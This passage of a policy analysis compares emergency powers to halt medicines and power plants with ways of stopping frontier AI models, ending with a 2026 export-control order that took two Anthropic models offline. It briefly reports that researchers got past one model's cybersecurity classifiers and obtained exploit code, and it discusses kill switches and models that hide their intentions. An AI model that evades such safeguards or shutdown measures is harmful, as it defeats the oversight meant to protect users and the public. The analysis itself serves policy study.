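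On Friday, July 18, FDA officials asked Sarepta to stop all shipments that day. Sarepta refused, saying the data showed no new danger to patients who could still walk (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, *ELEVIDYS Update*, 2025). Sarepta (2025) also pointed out that the latest death involved a different product, disease and dose. The Associated Press called the refusal "highly unusual." On Monday evening, the company agreed to pause all US shipments from the end of the next day.

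Sarepta had good reason to give in even without an order. An analyst quoted in the Associated Press article *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* thought defiance would have "irreparably damaged" its relationship with the FDA. A company that needs the same officials to approve its next product cannot easily ignore them. This is an advantage of combining approval with suspension, because an emergency agency that approves nothing has only its formal powers. A frontier developer in the United States needs no approval for its next model, so an informal request would carry less weight unless the company feared something else, such as export controls or losing government contracts.

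According to the same article, the FDA usually asks the company first because formal removal can take months or years. But the FDA has a faster option for biological products such as Elevidys. Its regulations allow it to suspend a license without a prior hearing if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the product is unsafe and therefore a danger to health. The FDA asked the company instead, perhaps because its evidence about patients who could walk was limited.

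On July 28, six days after shipments paused, the FDA supported resuming treatment for those patients. It had concluded that Elevidys did not cause the recent death of an 8-year-old in Brazil. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* called the change a "head-scratcher" because the agency did not address the three deaths that had led to the pause. In November, the FDA added its most prominent safety warning and limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who could walk. That was close to what Sarepta was already doing when it refused to stop. The full pause therefore looks like a brief wrongful stop, although the FDA did not know in July what it would learn by November.

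### Ixchiq

A month later, the FDA did use its power over biological products, against Ixchiq, a vaccine for the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya. The FDA had approved it in November 2023 because it produced antibodies, before any study had measured how well it prevented the disease. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, and some recipients developed an illness resembling chikungunya.

Vinay Prasad writes in *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6* that on May 9, 2025, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. The FDA then spent almost three months negotiating a stronger label, which it approved on August 6. On August 15, officials searched a database of reported side effects and found four additional serious cases. They telephoned the maker, Valneva, on August 21 to ask whether it would stop distribution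 voluntarily. It did not offer to, and the FDA suspended the license the next day.

Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) noted that the FDA had not previously combined a proposed withdrawal with an immediate suspension, and that the suspension rule does not directly provide for a hearing. Prasad could sign the order himself because the power to suspend biological products, unlike the power to suspend drugs, can be delegated, and it had been delegated to the head of the FDA's biologics center. The suspension came a week after the new reports, while phenformin's took 94 days from petition to order. But phenformin's supporters had a public hearing before the order, and four of the people who later sued spoke at it.

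The evidence against Ixchiq was serious but uneven. Officials knew of 32 serious cases among roughly 51,000 people who had received the vaccine, including 3 deaths, of which Prasad attributed one to the vaccine with high certainty. Those figures suggest about one serious case for every 740 people aged 65 or over, and one for every 4,700 younger people. The FDA also compared the vaccine's harms with the hospital stays it might prevent in travelers to an outbreak. For people aged 65 and over on a six-month trip, the numbers were close:

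| Traveler | Hospital stays prevented per 100,000 | Serious side effects per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 12 to 64, up to 4 weeks | 7 | 485 |
| Aged 65 and over, up to 4 weeks | 37 | 250 |
| Aged 12 to 64, 6 months | 41 | 485 |
| Aged 65 and over, 6 months | 220 | 250 |

The comparison assumed the vaccine was 97 percent effective, which was generous. But its figure for side effects in younger people, 485 per 100,000, is more than 20 times the rate in the reports. Voluntary reporting misses many cases, which may explain part of the gap.

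The new evidence in August was modest. All four new cases came from abroad, and three of the patients were at least 70. Prasad emphasized the fourth, a 55-year-old man who had symptoms of meningitis or encephalitis and was recovering. He was the seventh patient under 65 with a serious reaction, so the FDA already knew of six when it approved the new label. The biologics center had also changed leaders. George Tidmarsh was its acting director in early August, and Prasad was in charge when it suspended the license 16 days after the label change. The change of director may have mattered as much as the new cases.

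As with Cruise, Valneva's temporary suspension became permanent. In January 2026 the company asked the FDA to revoke its license, and the FDA did so (*Biologics License Voluntary Revocation*, 2026). The revocation also released Valneva from its duty to run further studies that could have shown whether the suspension was right, including a randomized trial that would have vaccinated at least 10,000 people.

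### Reluctance, missing powers and slow evidence

An agency is reluctant if it has enough evidence and the power to act but does not. The table shows which of the main delays meet this test.

| Delay | Did the FDA have the power? | Was the evidence clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Phenformin: about 7 months from the advisers' recommendation to the start of a withdrawal | Yes | Fairly, since the advisers were unanimous |
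| Vioxx: about 2 years from the naproxen trial to the stronger label | Only to withdraw the drug, not to order a new label | No |
| Makena: about a year from the advisers' first vote to the proposed withdrawal | Yes | Partly: the trial had failed, but the advisers split 9 to 7 |
| Makena: 30 months from the proposal to the withdrawal | Only after a hearing | Yes |
| Elevidys: 15 days from learning of the third death to the request | Yes | Not for patients who could walk |
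| Ixchiq: 15 weeks from the recommended pause to the suspension | Yes | Partly, and more so for older people |

Phenformin is the most plausible case in which the FDA may have been reluctant to halt a drug it had approved, followed by the year before it proposed withdrawing Makena. In both cases, the agency may instead have been busy or cautious. The longest delay with a clear cause was Makena's 30 months, which came from a hearing required by law. Moving the power to another agency would not have shortened that delay if the new agency had to hold the same hearing.

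The biologics center had changed leaders before the two cases from 2025, so they don't show that officials will readily reverse their own approvals. Peter Marks led the center when it approved both products, and he had overruled his own reviewers in favor of Elevidys. Prasad, who succeeded him in 2025, had publicly criticized that approval. A change of leaders can therefore give an agency some of the benefit of a separate authority, but only by accident. It can also create the opposite problem, since new leaders may be too quick to stop what their predecessors approved. Requiring someone other than the approving official to review each suspension would not remove that bias, though published reasons would make it easier to spot.

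### Medicines in the European Union

The EU gives more than one body the power to stop a medicine's use. For many medicines, the European Commission grants a single EU-wide authorization on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose scientists assess the evidence. The Commission can later suspend or revoke that authorization. But under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, a national government can also suspend a medicine's use on its own territory if it needs to act urgently to protect health. The government must inform the Commission and the EMA by the next working day, which starts an EU-wide review. The national suspension can last until the Commission makes a final decision.

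European countries paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in March 2021 after reports of rare blood clots. Denmark suspended it on March 11, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on March 15, before the EMA had finished its review. On March 18, the EMA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries soon resumed using the vaccine. Denmark stopped using it permanently in April. The national pauses were fast, but they interrupted vaccination during a pandemic, and they were hardly independent judgments, since governments were reacting to the same reports and to one another. The EMA had recommended the vaccine in January, so its support for continued use fits the theory that agencies defend their own approvals, but it also fits the evidence that COVID-19 was more dangerous than the vaccine for most older people.

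Ixchiq gives a more direct comparison with the United States. In May 2025, after serious reactions to the vaccine during an outbreak on the French island of La Réunion, the EMA began a review and recommended a temporary restriction for people aged 65 and over. It announced on July 11 that the restriction would end. Six weeks later, the FDA suspended the vaccine for everyone. Both regulators had authorized Ixchiq, so prior approval alone cannot explain why only the FDA suspended it. They may have weighed the benefits differently, since chikungunya was spreading in part of France, while most Americans would encounter it only when traveling.

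### How long 462 withdrawals took

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the scandals. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched the World Health Organization's records, regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases for every medicine that regulators or makers had withdrawn over side effects. They found 644 withdrawn products and excluded 182, mostly herbal or nonprescription medicines and products withdrawn for commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, they looked up when it went on sale, when somebody first reported the side effect, and when a country first withdrew it.

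| Median interval | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the side effect | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The medians do not sum because each interval's median is calculated separately. The delays varied widely, and for a quarter of all the products, at least 15 years passed between the first report and the first withdrawal.

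Side effects of newer medicines appeared in the medical literature sooner after launch, but among products launched after 1960, the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shrink. Better monitoring alone would therefore not be enough, because an AI regulator that received incident reports within a day could still take months to decide what to do about them.

Onakpoya and colleagues did not measure whether regulators were protecting their earlier decisions. Manufacturers made many of the withdrawals, and a single report is often too weak to justify removing a medicine that helps people. In 71 percent of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal consisted of case reports, which describe individual patients without a comparison group. The share was 35 percent for products launched since 2000, but there were only 26 of them. The study also left out dangerous medicines that nobody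 withdrew, so it cannot show how common those are.

Countries often disagreed about the same drug. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some of the 179 may have been sold in few other countries, so these figures may somewhat overstate the disagreement. African countries withdrew 63 products, compared with 309 in Europe. The WHO judged that 39 percent of African countries lacked adequate regulatory capacity, and many relied on assessments that regulators elsewhere had made for other populations. A regulator that borrows another country's approval may have little pride invested in it, but may also lack the staff to notice when the drug is causing harm.

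## Whether stopping can do more harm than continuing, and what grid emergency powers show

When the US government suspended the diabetes drug phenformin, patients had 90 days to change treatment. People who lose electricity usually get no warning, and in extreme weather some of them die. Yet grid operators sometimes cut customers off on purpose, because a small shortage can otherwise black out a whole region. In August 2003, operators in Ohio did not cut customers off in time, and about 50 million people lost power. Operators in Texas cut customers off in February 2021, which saved the grid but left millions of people in freezing homes. Since May 2025, the US Energy Secretary has used an emergency power to forbid companies from closing old power plants.

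### Who controls the grid

American law divides authority over the grid among several bodies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry organization, drafts reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Regional system operators, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic states and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) in the Midwest, balance supply and demand.

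| Body | Power | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulators | Permit most power plants and review plans to close them | An application or planning review | None |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licenses nuclear plants | An application | 40 years at first, renewable |
| FERC | Licenses most nonfederal hydropower projects; approves reliability standards | An application or a proposed standard | Up to 50 years for hydropower licenses; none for standards |
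| System operators | Order utilities to disconnect customers | Demand is about to exceed supply, or lines are about to overload | Until the grid is secure |
| Energy Secretary, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | Orders plants to run, connect or deliver power | War, or an emergency such as a shortage of electricity | 90 days, renewable, if the order conflicts with environmental law; otherwise none |
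| Energy Secretary, under section 215A of the same act | Orders emergency measures to protect or restore the grid | The President declares a grid security emergency in writing | 15 days, renewable if the President declares that the need continues |

The Secretary of Energy can use either emergency power without notice or a hearing. Section 202(c) covers sudden increases in demand, shortages of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, and "other causes," so the Secretary can argue that almost any supply problem qualifies. Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is limited to cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and physical attacks. It also requires the President and the Secretary to agree, although the President can fire the Secretary.

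System operators have the fastest emergency authority because a power shortage can worsen before anyone else has time to act. Generators across a region run in step, at 60 cycles per second in the United States. If demand exceeds supply, they slow down. If they slow too much, protective equipment disconnects them to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Operators therefore have the authority to order utilities to disconnect customers within minutes. If the frequency falls far enough, automatic switches disconnect customers within about a second.

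Grid operators can cut power during a shortage without federal approval for each cut. FERC approves the standards years in advance, utilities choose which neighborhoods they would disconnect, and operators move through three published alert levels as the shortage worsens. At the third level, they are disconnecting customers or about to. FERC and the operators share authority without delaying each other because FERC finishes its work before the emergency begins.

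### The August 2003 blackout

The 2003 blackout began with a utility that had the power to cut customers off but did not know that it needed to. FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. On the afternoon of August 14, its high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected one by one, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The times come from the final report of the US and Canadian governments' joint task force:

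| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails, and its operators don't notice |
| 3:05 p.m. | The first major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 3:32 p.m. | A second line disconnects |
| 3:41 p.m. | A third line disconnects |
| 4:06 p.m. | The overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnects, and the failure spreads out of control |
| 4:13 p.m. | The collapse is essentially over, and more than 260 power plants have shut down |

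The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 p.m. Instead, eight states and Ontario lost 61,800 megawatts. Parts of the United States had no power for up to four days, and researchers later linked about 90 deaths in New York City to the outage.

A cut of 1,500 megawatts is about 2.4 percent of what the region eventually lost. If harm is proportional to the megawatts lost and the cut was sure to work, FirstEnergy should have made it as soon as the probability of a wider collapse passed 2.4 percent. With a threshold that low, operators will usually cut off customers when no collapse would have happened. People in Cleveland might have accepted this if they understood the odds, but a utility that blacked out the city 10 times to prevent one disaster would probably be sued.

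FirstEnergy's operators had about 25 minutes between the loss of the third line and the start of the uncontrolled collapse. They had the legal authority to act and plenty of customers they could disconnect. But their screens showed no alarms, and they did not piece together the warnings they received by telephone. MISO, which was supposed to monitor the wider area, had trouble with its own monitoring software that afternoon. MISO and PJM also had no joint procedure for when one of them saw a danger on the other's side of their boundary. Another body with the power to order disconnections would have helped only if it had better information than FirstEnergy and MISO.

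Automatic stops also made the disaster worse. A protective relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, which had not touched a tree, because the line's high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. Similar relays then helped the failure spread. The relays worked as set, but engineers had chosen the settings to protect individual lines rather than the region.

NERC afterward required FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 megawatts in the area within 10 minutes of an order. In 2005, Congress made reliability standards mandatory. Utilities had followed them voluntarily until then, much as American developers now submit frontier models for testing.

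### Texas in February 2021

The Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), cut power to customers soon enough to keep the grid running. In the early hours of February 15, 2021, extreme cold was disabling power plants and their natural gas supply while people turned up their heating. ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 megawatts of cuts at about 1:20 a.m. Plants kept failing, and the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 cycles per second for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, many more generators could have disconnected, and the whole grid might have collapsed. By shortly after 2 a.m., ERCOT had ordered about 10,500 megawatts of cuts.

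The cuts lasted almost three days and peaked at 20,000 megawatts, about a quarter of the power Texans would otherwise have used. More than 4.5 million people lost power. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to cold. Some of those people would have died even with the power on, for example in crashes on icy roads, but many froze in homes without heating.

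Even so, ERCOT was almost certainly right to order the cuts. Officials said that restarting the grid after a complete collapse could have taken weeks. If it had taken just one week, the cuts would have been worthwhile at any probability of collapse above about 11 percent, because disconnecting a quarter of demand for three days is equivalent to blacking out the whole state for 0.75 days. The probability was surely much higher, because the grid was four and a half minutes from the frequency limit.

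Much of the harm came from how utilities distributed the cuts. Outages were supposed to rotate between neighborhoods every hour or so. But utilities had exempted circuits that served hospitals and other essential users, and had reserved others for automatic cuts. The orders were so large that in many places utilities had to disconnect nearly every remaining circuit, which left none to rotate with. Some people lost power for days while others nearby never lost it.

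Utilities also disconnected some of the equipment that supplied natural gas to power plants, because its owners had never registered it as essential. Frozen wells and equipment caused most of the gas shortage, but these cuts worsened the power shortage they were meant to relieve. Texas has since required gas companies to identify such facilities. Even a justified shutdown can fail this way if the people who carry it out don't know what depends on the equipment or system they are switching off.

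The federal emergency power played a smaller part. On February 14, ERCOT asked the Energy Department for a section 202(c) order letting power plants exceed pollution limits, and got it the same day. That was very fast for a federal agency, but an order that took hours could only help before the grid's frequency began to fall.

### The emergency orders that keep power plants open

Until 2025, the Energy Department mostly used section 202(c) in this way. Under the first Trump and Biden administrations, it issued 12 orders at the request of utilities or grid operators, usually to let plants briefly exceed emissions limits, according to e-mc2.gr's *Unpacking Trump’s Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*. It still receives such requests. In October 2026, PJM asked to run a unit at the Wagner plant in Maryland, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright agreed 26 days later, according to Headwaters Wire's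 *US energy secretary renews order letting PJM run Maryland Wagner unit* (2026).

On May 23, 2025, Wright used the power to order Consumers Energy to keep its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan available. The company had planned to close the plant on May 31 and had spent several years arranging to replace it. Michigan's utility regulator and MISO had both approved the plan. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit noted their finding that the replacements would more than offset the lost generation.

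According to Utility Dive, the Department of Energy relied on a NERC report that predicted an elevated risk of outages in MISO's region that summer. The department has renewed the order six times, most recently in November 2026, when it argued in *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) that the original emergency conditions "persist." If the latest renewal runs its full term, Campbell will have stayed open for more than 20 months after its planned closure.

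A second series of orders covers two units at the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia. Constellation Energy had also planned to close these on May 31, 2025, and Wright issued the first order the day before. The latest order runs from November 21, 2026, to February 18, 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic* (2026). The case for intervention was somewhat stronger here, because PJM had warned of a growing shortage and supported the first order as a temporary measure. The department has also kept coal plants open in Washington, Indiana and Colorado, according to the law firm Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

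#### What the Campbell orders cost

The first order on the Campbell plant cost a net $42 million after the plant earned $78 million from the regional market, according to Utility Dive. The total had reached $259 million by the end of June 2026, according to Plumer (2026) in *Court Strikes Down Trump Order to Keep an Aging Coal-Burning Plant Running*. That is about $650,000 a day since the planned closure. By November the total was more than $300 million, according to Walton (2026) in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

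Electricity customers across the region are likely to pay. In its August 2025 *Order on Complaint*, FERC agreed to a rule for spreading the costs and declined to wait for the courts to decide whether the emergency order was lawful. Customers in Wisconsin alone faced an estimated $117 million over several years (Kiefer, 2026, *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open*).

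The department says that keeping plants like Campbell available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Outsiders can't easily check this, because it depends on how the grid would have coped without the plant. As a rough estimate, if each megawatt-hour of electricity that customers go without costs them $10,000, Campbell would have had to prevent about 26,000 megawatt-hours of outages to justify $259 million. That is about 18 hours at its full capacity of 1,420 megawatts. American planners usually aim for a shortage on no more than one day in 10 years. To be worth the money, the plant would have had to prevent far more outages in 13 months than planners normally expect, which seems unlikely unless the region was in much worse shape than MISO and Michigan had found.

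The best argument for the first order is that closing a plant is hard to reverse. Once the workers have left and demolition has begun, it can't reopen in time for the next heat wave. If officials genuinely doubt a replacement plan, keeping the plant open for 90 days while they check the plan costs relatively little. That argument gets weaker with each renewal, since 18 months is plenty of time to finish checking.

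#### What the court decided

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first order. At the hearing, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked the government's lawyer what limited the Secretary's discretion to foresee a shortage. The lawyer replied that an order needed substantial evidence "commensurate with the scope of the order," Inside Climate News reported.

On September 11, 2026, a three-judge panel struck down the order. Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies only when inadequate supply threatens substantial harm and the Energy Department, rather than the states, must act immediately. The Federal Power Act leaves decisions about power plants to the states, and the panel treated the emergency power as a last resort for when states, utilities and grid operators can't or won't respond. It also warned that the department's reading invited "frequent federal interventions"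 (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

A useful rule for divided authority is that an emergency agency may override the approving body only if it identifies a danger too urgent to leave to that body, not merely because it would have decided differently.

The ruling had little immediate effect, because the order had expired more than a year earlier:

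| Date | Event | Days since the first order |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2025 | First order on Campbell | 0 |
| June 18, 2025 | Public interest groups ask the department to reconsider | 26 |
| August 21, 2025 | First order expires, and the second takes effect | 90 |
| September 8, 2025 | The department answers the objections | 108 |
| May 15, 2026 | The appeals court hears the case | 357 |
| September 11, 2026 | The court strikes down the first order | 476 |
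| November 14, 2026 | The department announces the seventh order | 540 |

Consumers Energy kept the plant running after the ruling because a later order was still in force. In late October, the department asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). A group of states led by West Virginia supported a rehearing, arguing that the panel had limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid," as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reported. Locally, the county's commissioners had voted 9 to 1 to urge a halt to the planned closure, according to Leach (2026) in *Cost of the Campbell*.

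Opponents object to more than the cost. The Niskanen Center (2025) argued in a court brief that the order could upset the balance between federal regulation, state planning and regional markets. A utility has less reason to build a replacement if the federal government may keep the old plant running and competing with it. Wisconsin's governor, Evers (2026), called the orders a misuse of emergency authority.

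The department kept Campbell open for well over a year despite the 90-day limit, by renewing its order. The same Secretary decided each renewal, largely on the same facts. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because the Commerce Secretary could keep renewing a 90-day suspension of an AI model. A developer could win its case against the first order while the fourth kept its model offline. Requiring a judge to approve the second renewal would limit the power more effectively than shortening the 90-day limit.

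### Cutting power to data centers

Texas has extended the operators' power to data centers where companies run AI models. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, covers customers that use at least 75 megawatts at one site, including many new data centers. Customers of this size that connect to the grid after 2025 must accept equipment or procedures that let utilities reduce their supply when ERCOT is already ordering cuts to ordinary customers. The law exempts some essential industrial and gas facilities. It also lets ERCOT tell certain large customers to switch to their own backup generators or use less power, and creates a voluntary program that pays large customers to reduce demand when ERCOT expects a shortage.

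This "kill switch," as news reports called it, would be a poor way to stop a dangerous AI model. ERCOT can use it only during a power emergency, whatever the model is doing. Backup generators could keep the servers running, and a developer could move the work to another state. Cutting the power would also interrupt everyone else whose software ran in the same building, possibly including the people investigating the model.

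The law is more relevant to wrongful stops. An electricity shortage could shut down an AI service that nobody has found fault with, so a hospital that relies on an AI service in Texas needs a plan for outages. The law makes these interruptions more predictable, because data center companies know the conditions before they connect to the grid and can price the risk or install generators. After the 2021 storm, it is also easy to defend asking a data center to delay training its models by a day so that a family can heat its home.

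### What frontier model regulators could copy

The most valuable idea is to agree on a trigger before an emergency. In the earlier example, the cybersecurity agency needed 12 hours to detect that attackers could alter the doses a medical service displayed and 10 hours to decide what to do, and the operator needed 3 hours to comply. Suppose the health regulator had already approved a rule that the operator must stop displaying doses if an independent program checks a sample against the official guidelines and finds more than one in 10,000 wrong. That would eliminate the 10 hours spent deciding and reduce the total from 25 hours to 15. If the program also detected the fault within an hour, the total would be 4 hours. The health regulator would no longer need to be available on a Friday night, because it would already have approved the rule.

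But the grid has a reliable measure of danger, which AI often lacks. Every operator in Texas could see the frequency fall, and engineers knew roughly when generators would disconnect. Wrong doses are similarly easy to count. There is no such number for a model that hides its intentions, and developers and officials may disagree about whether it is dangerous. Automatic triggers therefore suit narrow, measurable faults better than loss of control. They also need regular testing, including for what else they might shut down, because the relays in 2003 worked as designed and still made the blackout worse.

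Partial cuts can be applied to AI systems only with some adjustment. Grid operators can disconnect almost any 1,500 megawatts in the right area, because how the power was being used makes little difference to the grid. Disconnecting a random 2 percent of an AI model's users would remove only about 2 percent of the danger and would probably miss an attacker. Officials have to find and restrict the capability or accounts causing the harm, much as California's motor vehicle department restricted Waymo's cars on freeways. If they can't do this in time, a small cut may give false reassurance.

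Grid operators and AI developers also have different financial interests in the decision to stop. ERCOT does not own power plants or profit from selling electricity, so its operators had little financial reason to wait. A frontier developer usually operates its own model and would lose money if it stopped the model. FirstEnergy was closer to that position in 2003, although the task force blamed its failure mainly on poor awareness and preparation. An AI equivalent of a grid operator would need live data from the developer and permission to act on it, but no stake in sales. No such body exists for frontier models, and the official testers who come closest mostly see a model before release.

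Backup is easier to arrange for many AI services than for electricity. A hospital can't store enough power in batteries for a three-day outage, but it can keep printed dosing tables, a second company's model or last month's version of the same one. But the backup has to be able to handle the load. When a line failed in Ohio, its power moved to other lines and overloaded them. If the government took a popular model offline, its customers could likewise overwhelm a competitor's servers within minutes. Regulators should also ask which safety services depend on the model, to avoid repeating the mistake made in Texas, where power was cut to gas equipment that supplied power plants.

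Grid operators plan the restart as carefully as the shutdown. After a complete blackout, they begin with generators that can start without outside power, use them to supply nuclear plants' safety systems and other power stations, and then reconnect customers in small groups. A regulator could similarly return the dose-checking service first to a few hospitals where pharmacists can check every answer, and to the public last. The order would be public in advance, so no customer would have to lobby for an earlier place. However, grid operators learn within minutes whether a reconnected group is too much for the system, while an AI model with an unrepaired fault could work normally for weeks.

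## Whether an agency that did not review a model can stop it well, and what the June 2026 order shows

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a power meant for exports to take two of Anthropic's AI models offline around the world, much as the US Energy Secretary used a power meant for electricity shortages to keep old coal plants open. The bureau behind Lutnick's order does not test models itself. It got both models offline within hours, but over a weakness that other models on the market apparently shared. The public waited 19 days to regain access to the more widely used model.

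### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in important software.

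Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government heard about the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

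The times on June 12 come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026):

| Date in 2026 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| June 12, morning | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
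| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 16 | Talks in Washington reach an impasse |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The 90-minute deadline usually associated with the order was set in the telephone call, more than four hours before the letter. Both models were still online when that deadline passed. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic needed a little over four and a half hours to comply.

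### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive civilian technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes new controls that apply to everyone, but it can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the bureau has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. None of its earlier letters was as broad as the June 2026 order.

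Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign. Lutnick's letter required a license for every export of the two models, including deemed exports. It therefore covered a user in Paris, a French exchange student in Boston and many of Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

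American users lost the models because of an order that did not apply to them. Lutnick apparently intended this. A US official told Axios that when Amodei realized what the letter meant, he called Lutnick, who replied that taking the models offline was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, because a criminal in Ohio could exploit the bypass as easily as one in Moscow. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the criminal in Ohio would have kept access while a hospital in Toronto lost it.

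### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, according to Dawn. The other lets the department require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both provisions apply only to exports, and it is doubtful that a person who types a question into a hosted model receives one.

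The government's case is strongest for the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But the weights stay on the company's servers, and users see only the model's answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as the underlying technology was not transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, a step that would have been unnecessary if the department already had it.

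Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology. In 2016, the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a patient engineer can work backward from it to the source code.

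The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can distill a hosted model by asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Rozenshtein also suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it helps somebody develop a controlled hacking tool. That theory covers a working exploit but hardly a summary of a lease, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model. The letter also covered Canadians and Germans, although the provision on military intelligence is limited to certain countries.

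Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." He is probably right about ordinary users, but the government had a much better case regarding foreign employees who could copy the weights.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It dropped the case after the department lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented Legion and has criticized how the department handled the episode.

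### Whether Anthropic refused a repair

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's public account. He wrote that officials had told Amodei about the bypass and that Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

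These accounts may conflict less than they seem. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* reports that officials urged Amodei to remove the model voluntarily, and that he asked for more time and information but did not commit to doing so. He therefore seems to have declined to withdraw the model immediately, which is different from refusing to fix it. An Anthropic source told Axios that the officials who called at 1 p.m. gave no details of the threat. Still, Amazon had already sent Anthropic its findings, so the company could have offered to restrict Fable 5 while it investigated. Most of these details come from anonymous people with a stake in the dispute.

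The two sides also disagree about what the government had agreed to before the launch. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved Fable 5's release. An administration official complained that the company had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that a bypass was possible, because it doubts that any developer can make a model impossible to bypass. If that possibility were enough to block a release, no frontier model could be sold. The June executive order gave officials no power to approve a release, so any approval they gave did not protect Anthropic three days later.

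### Whether other models could do the same

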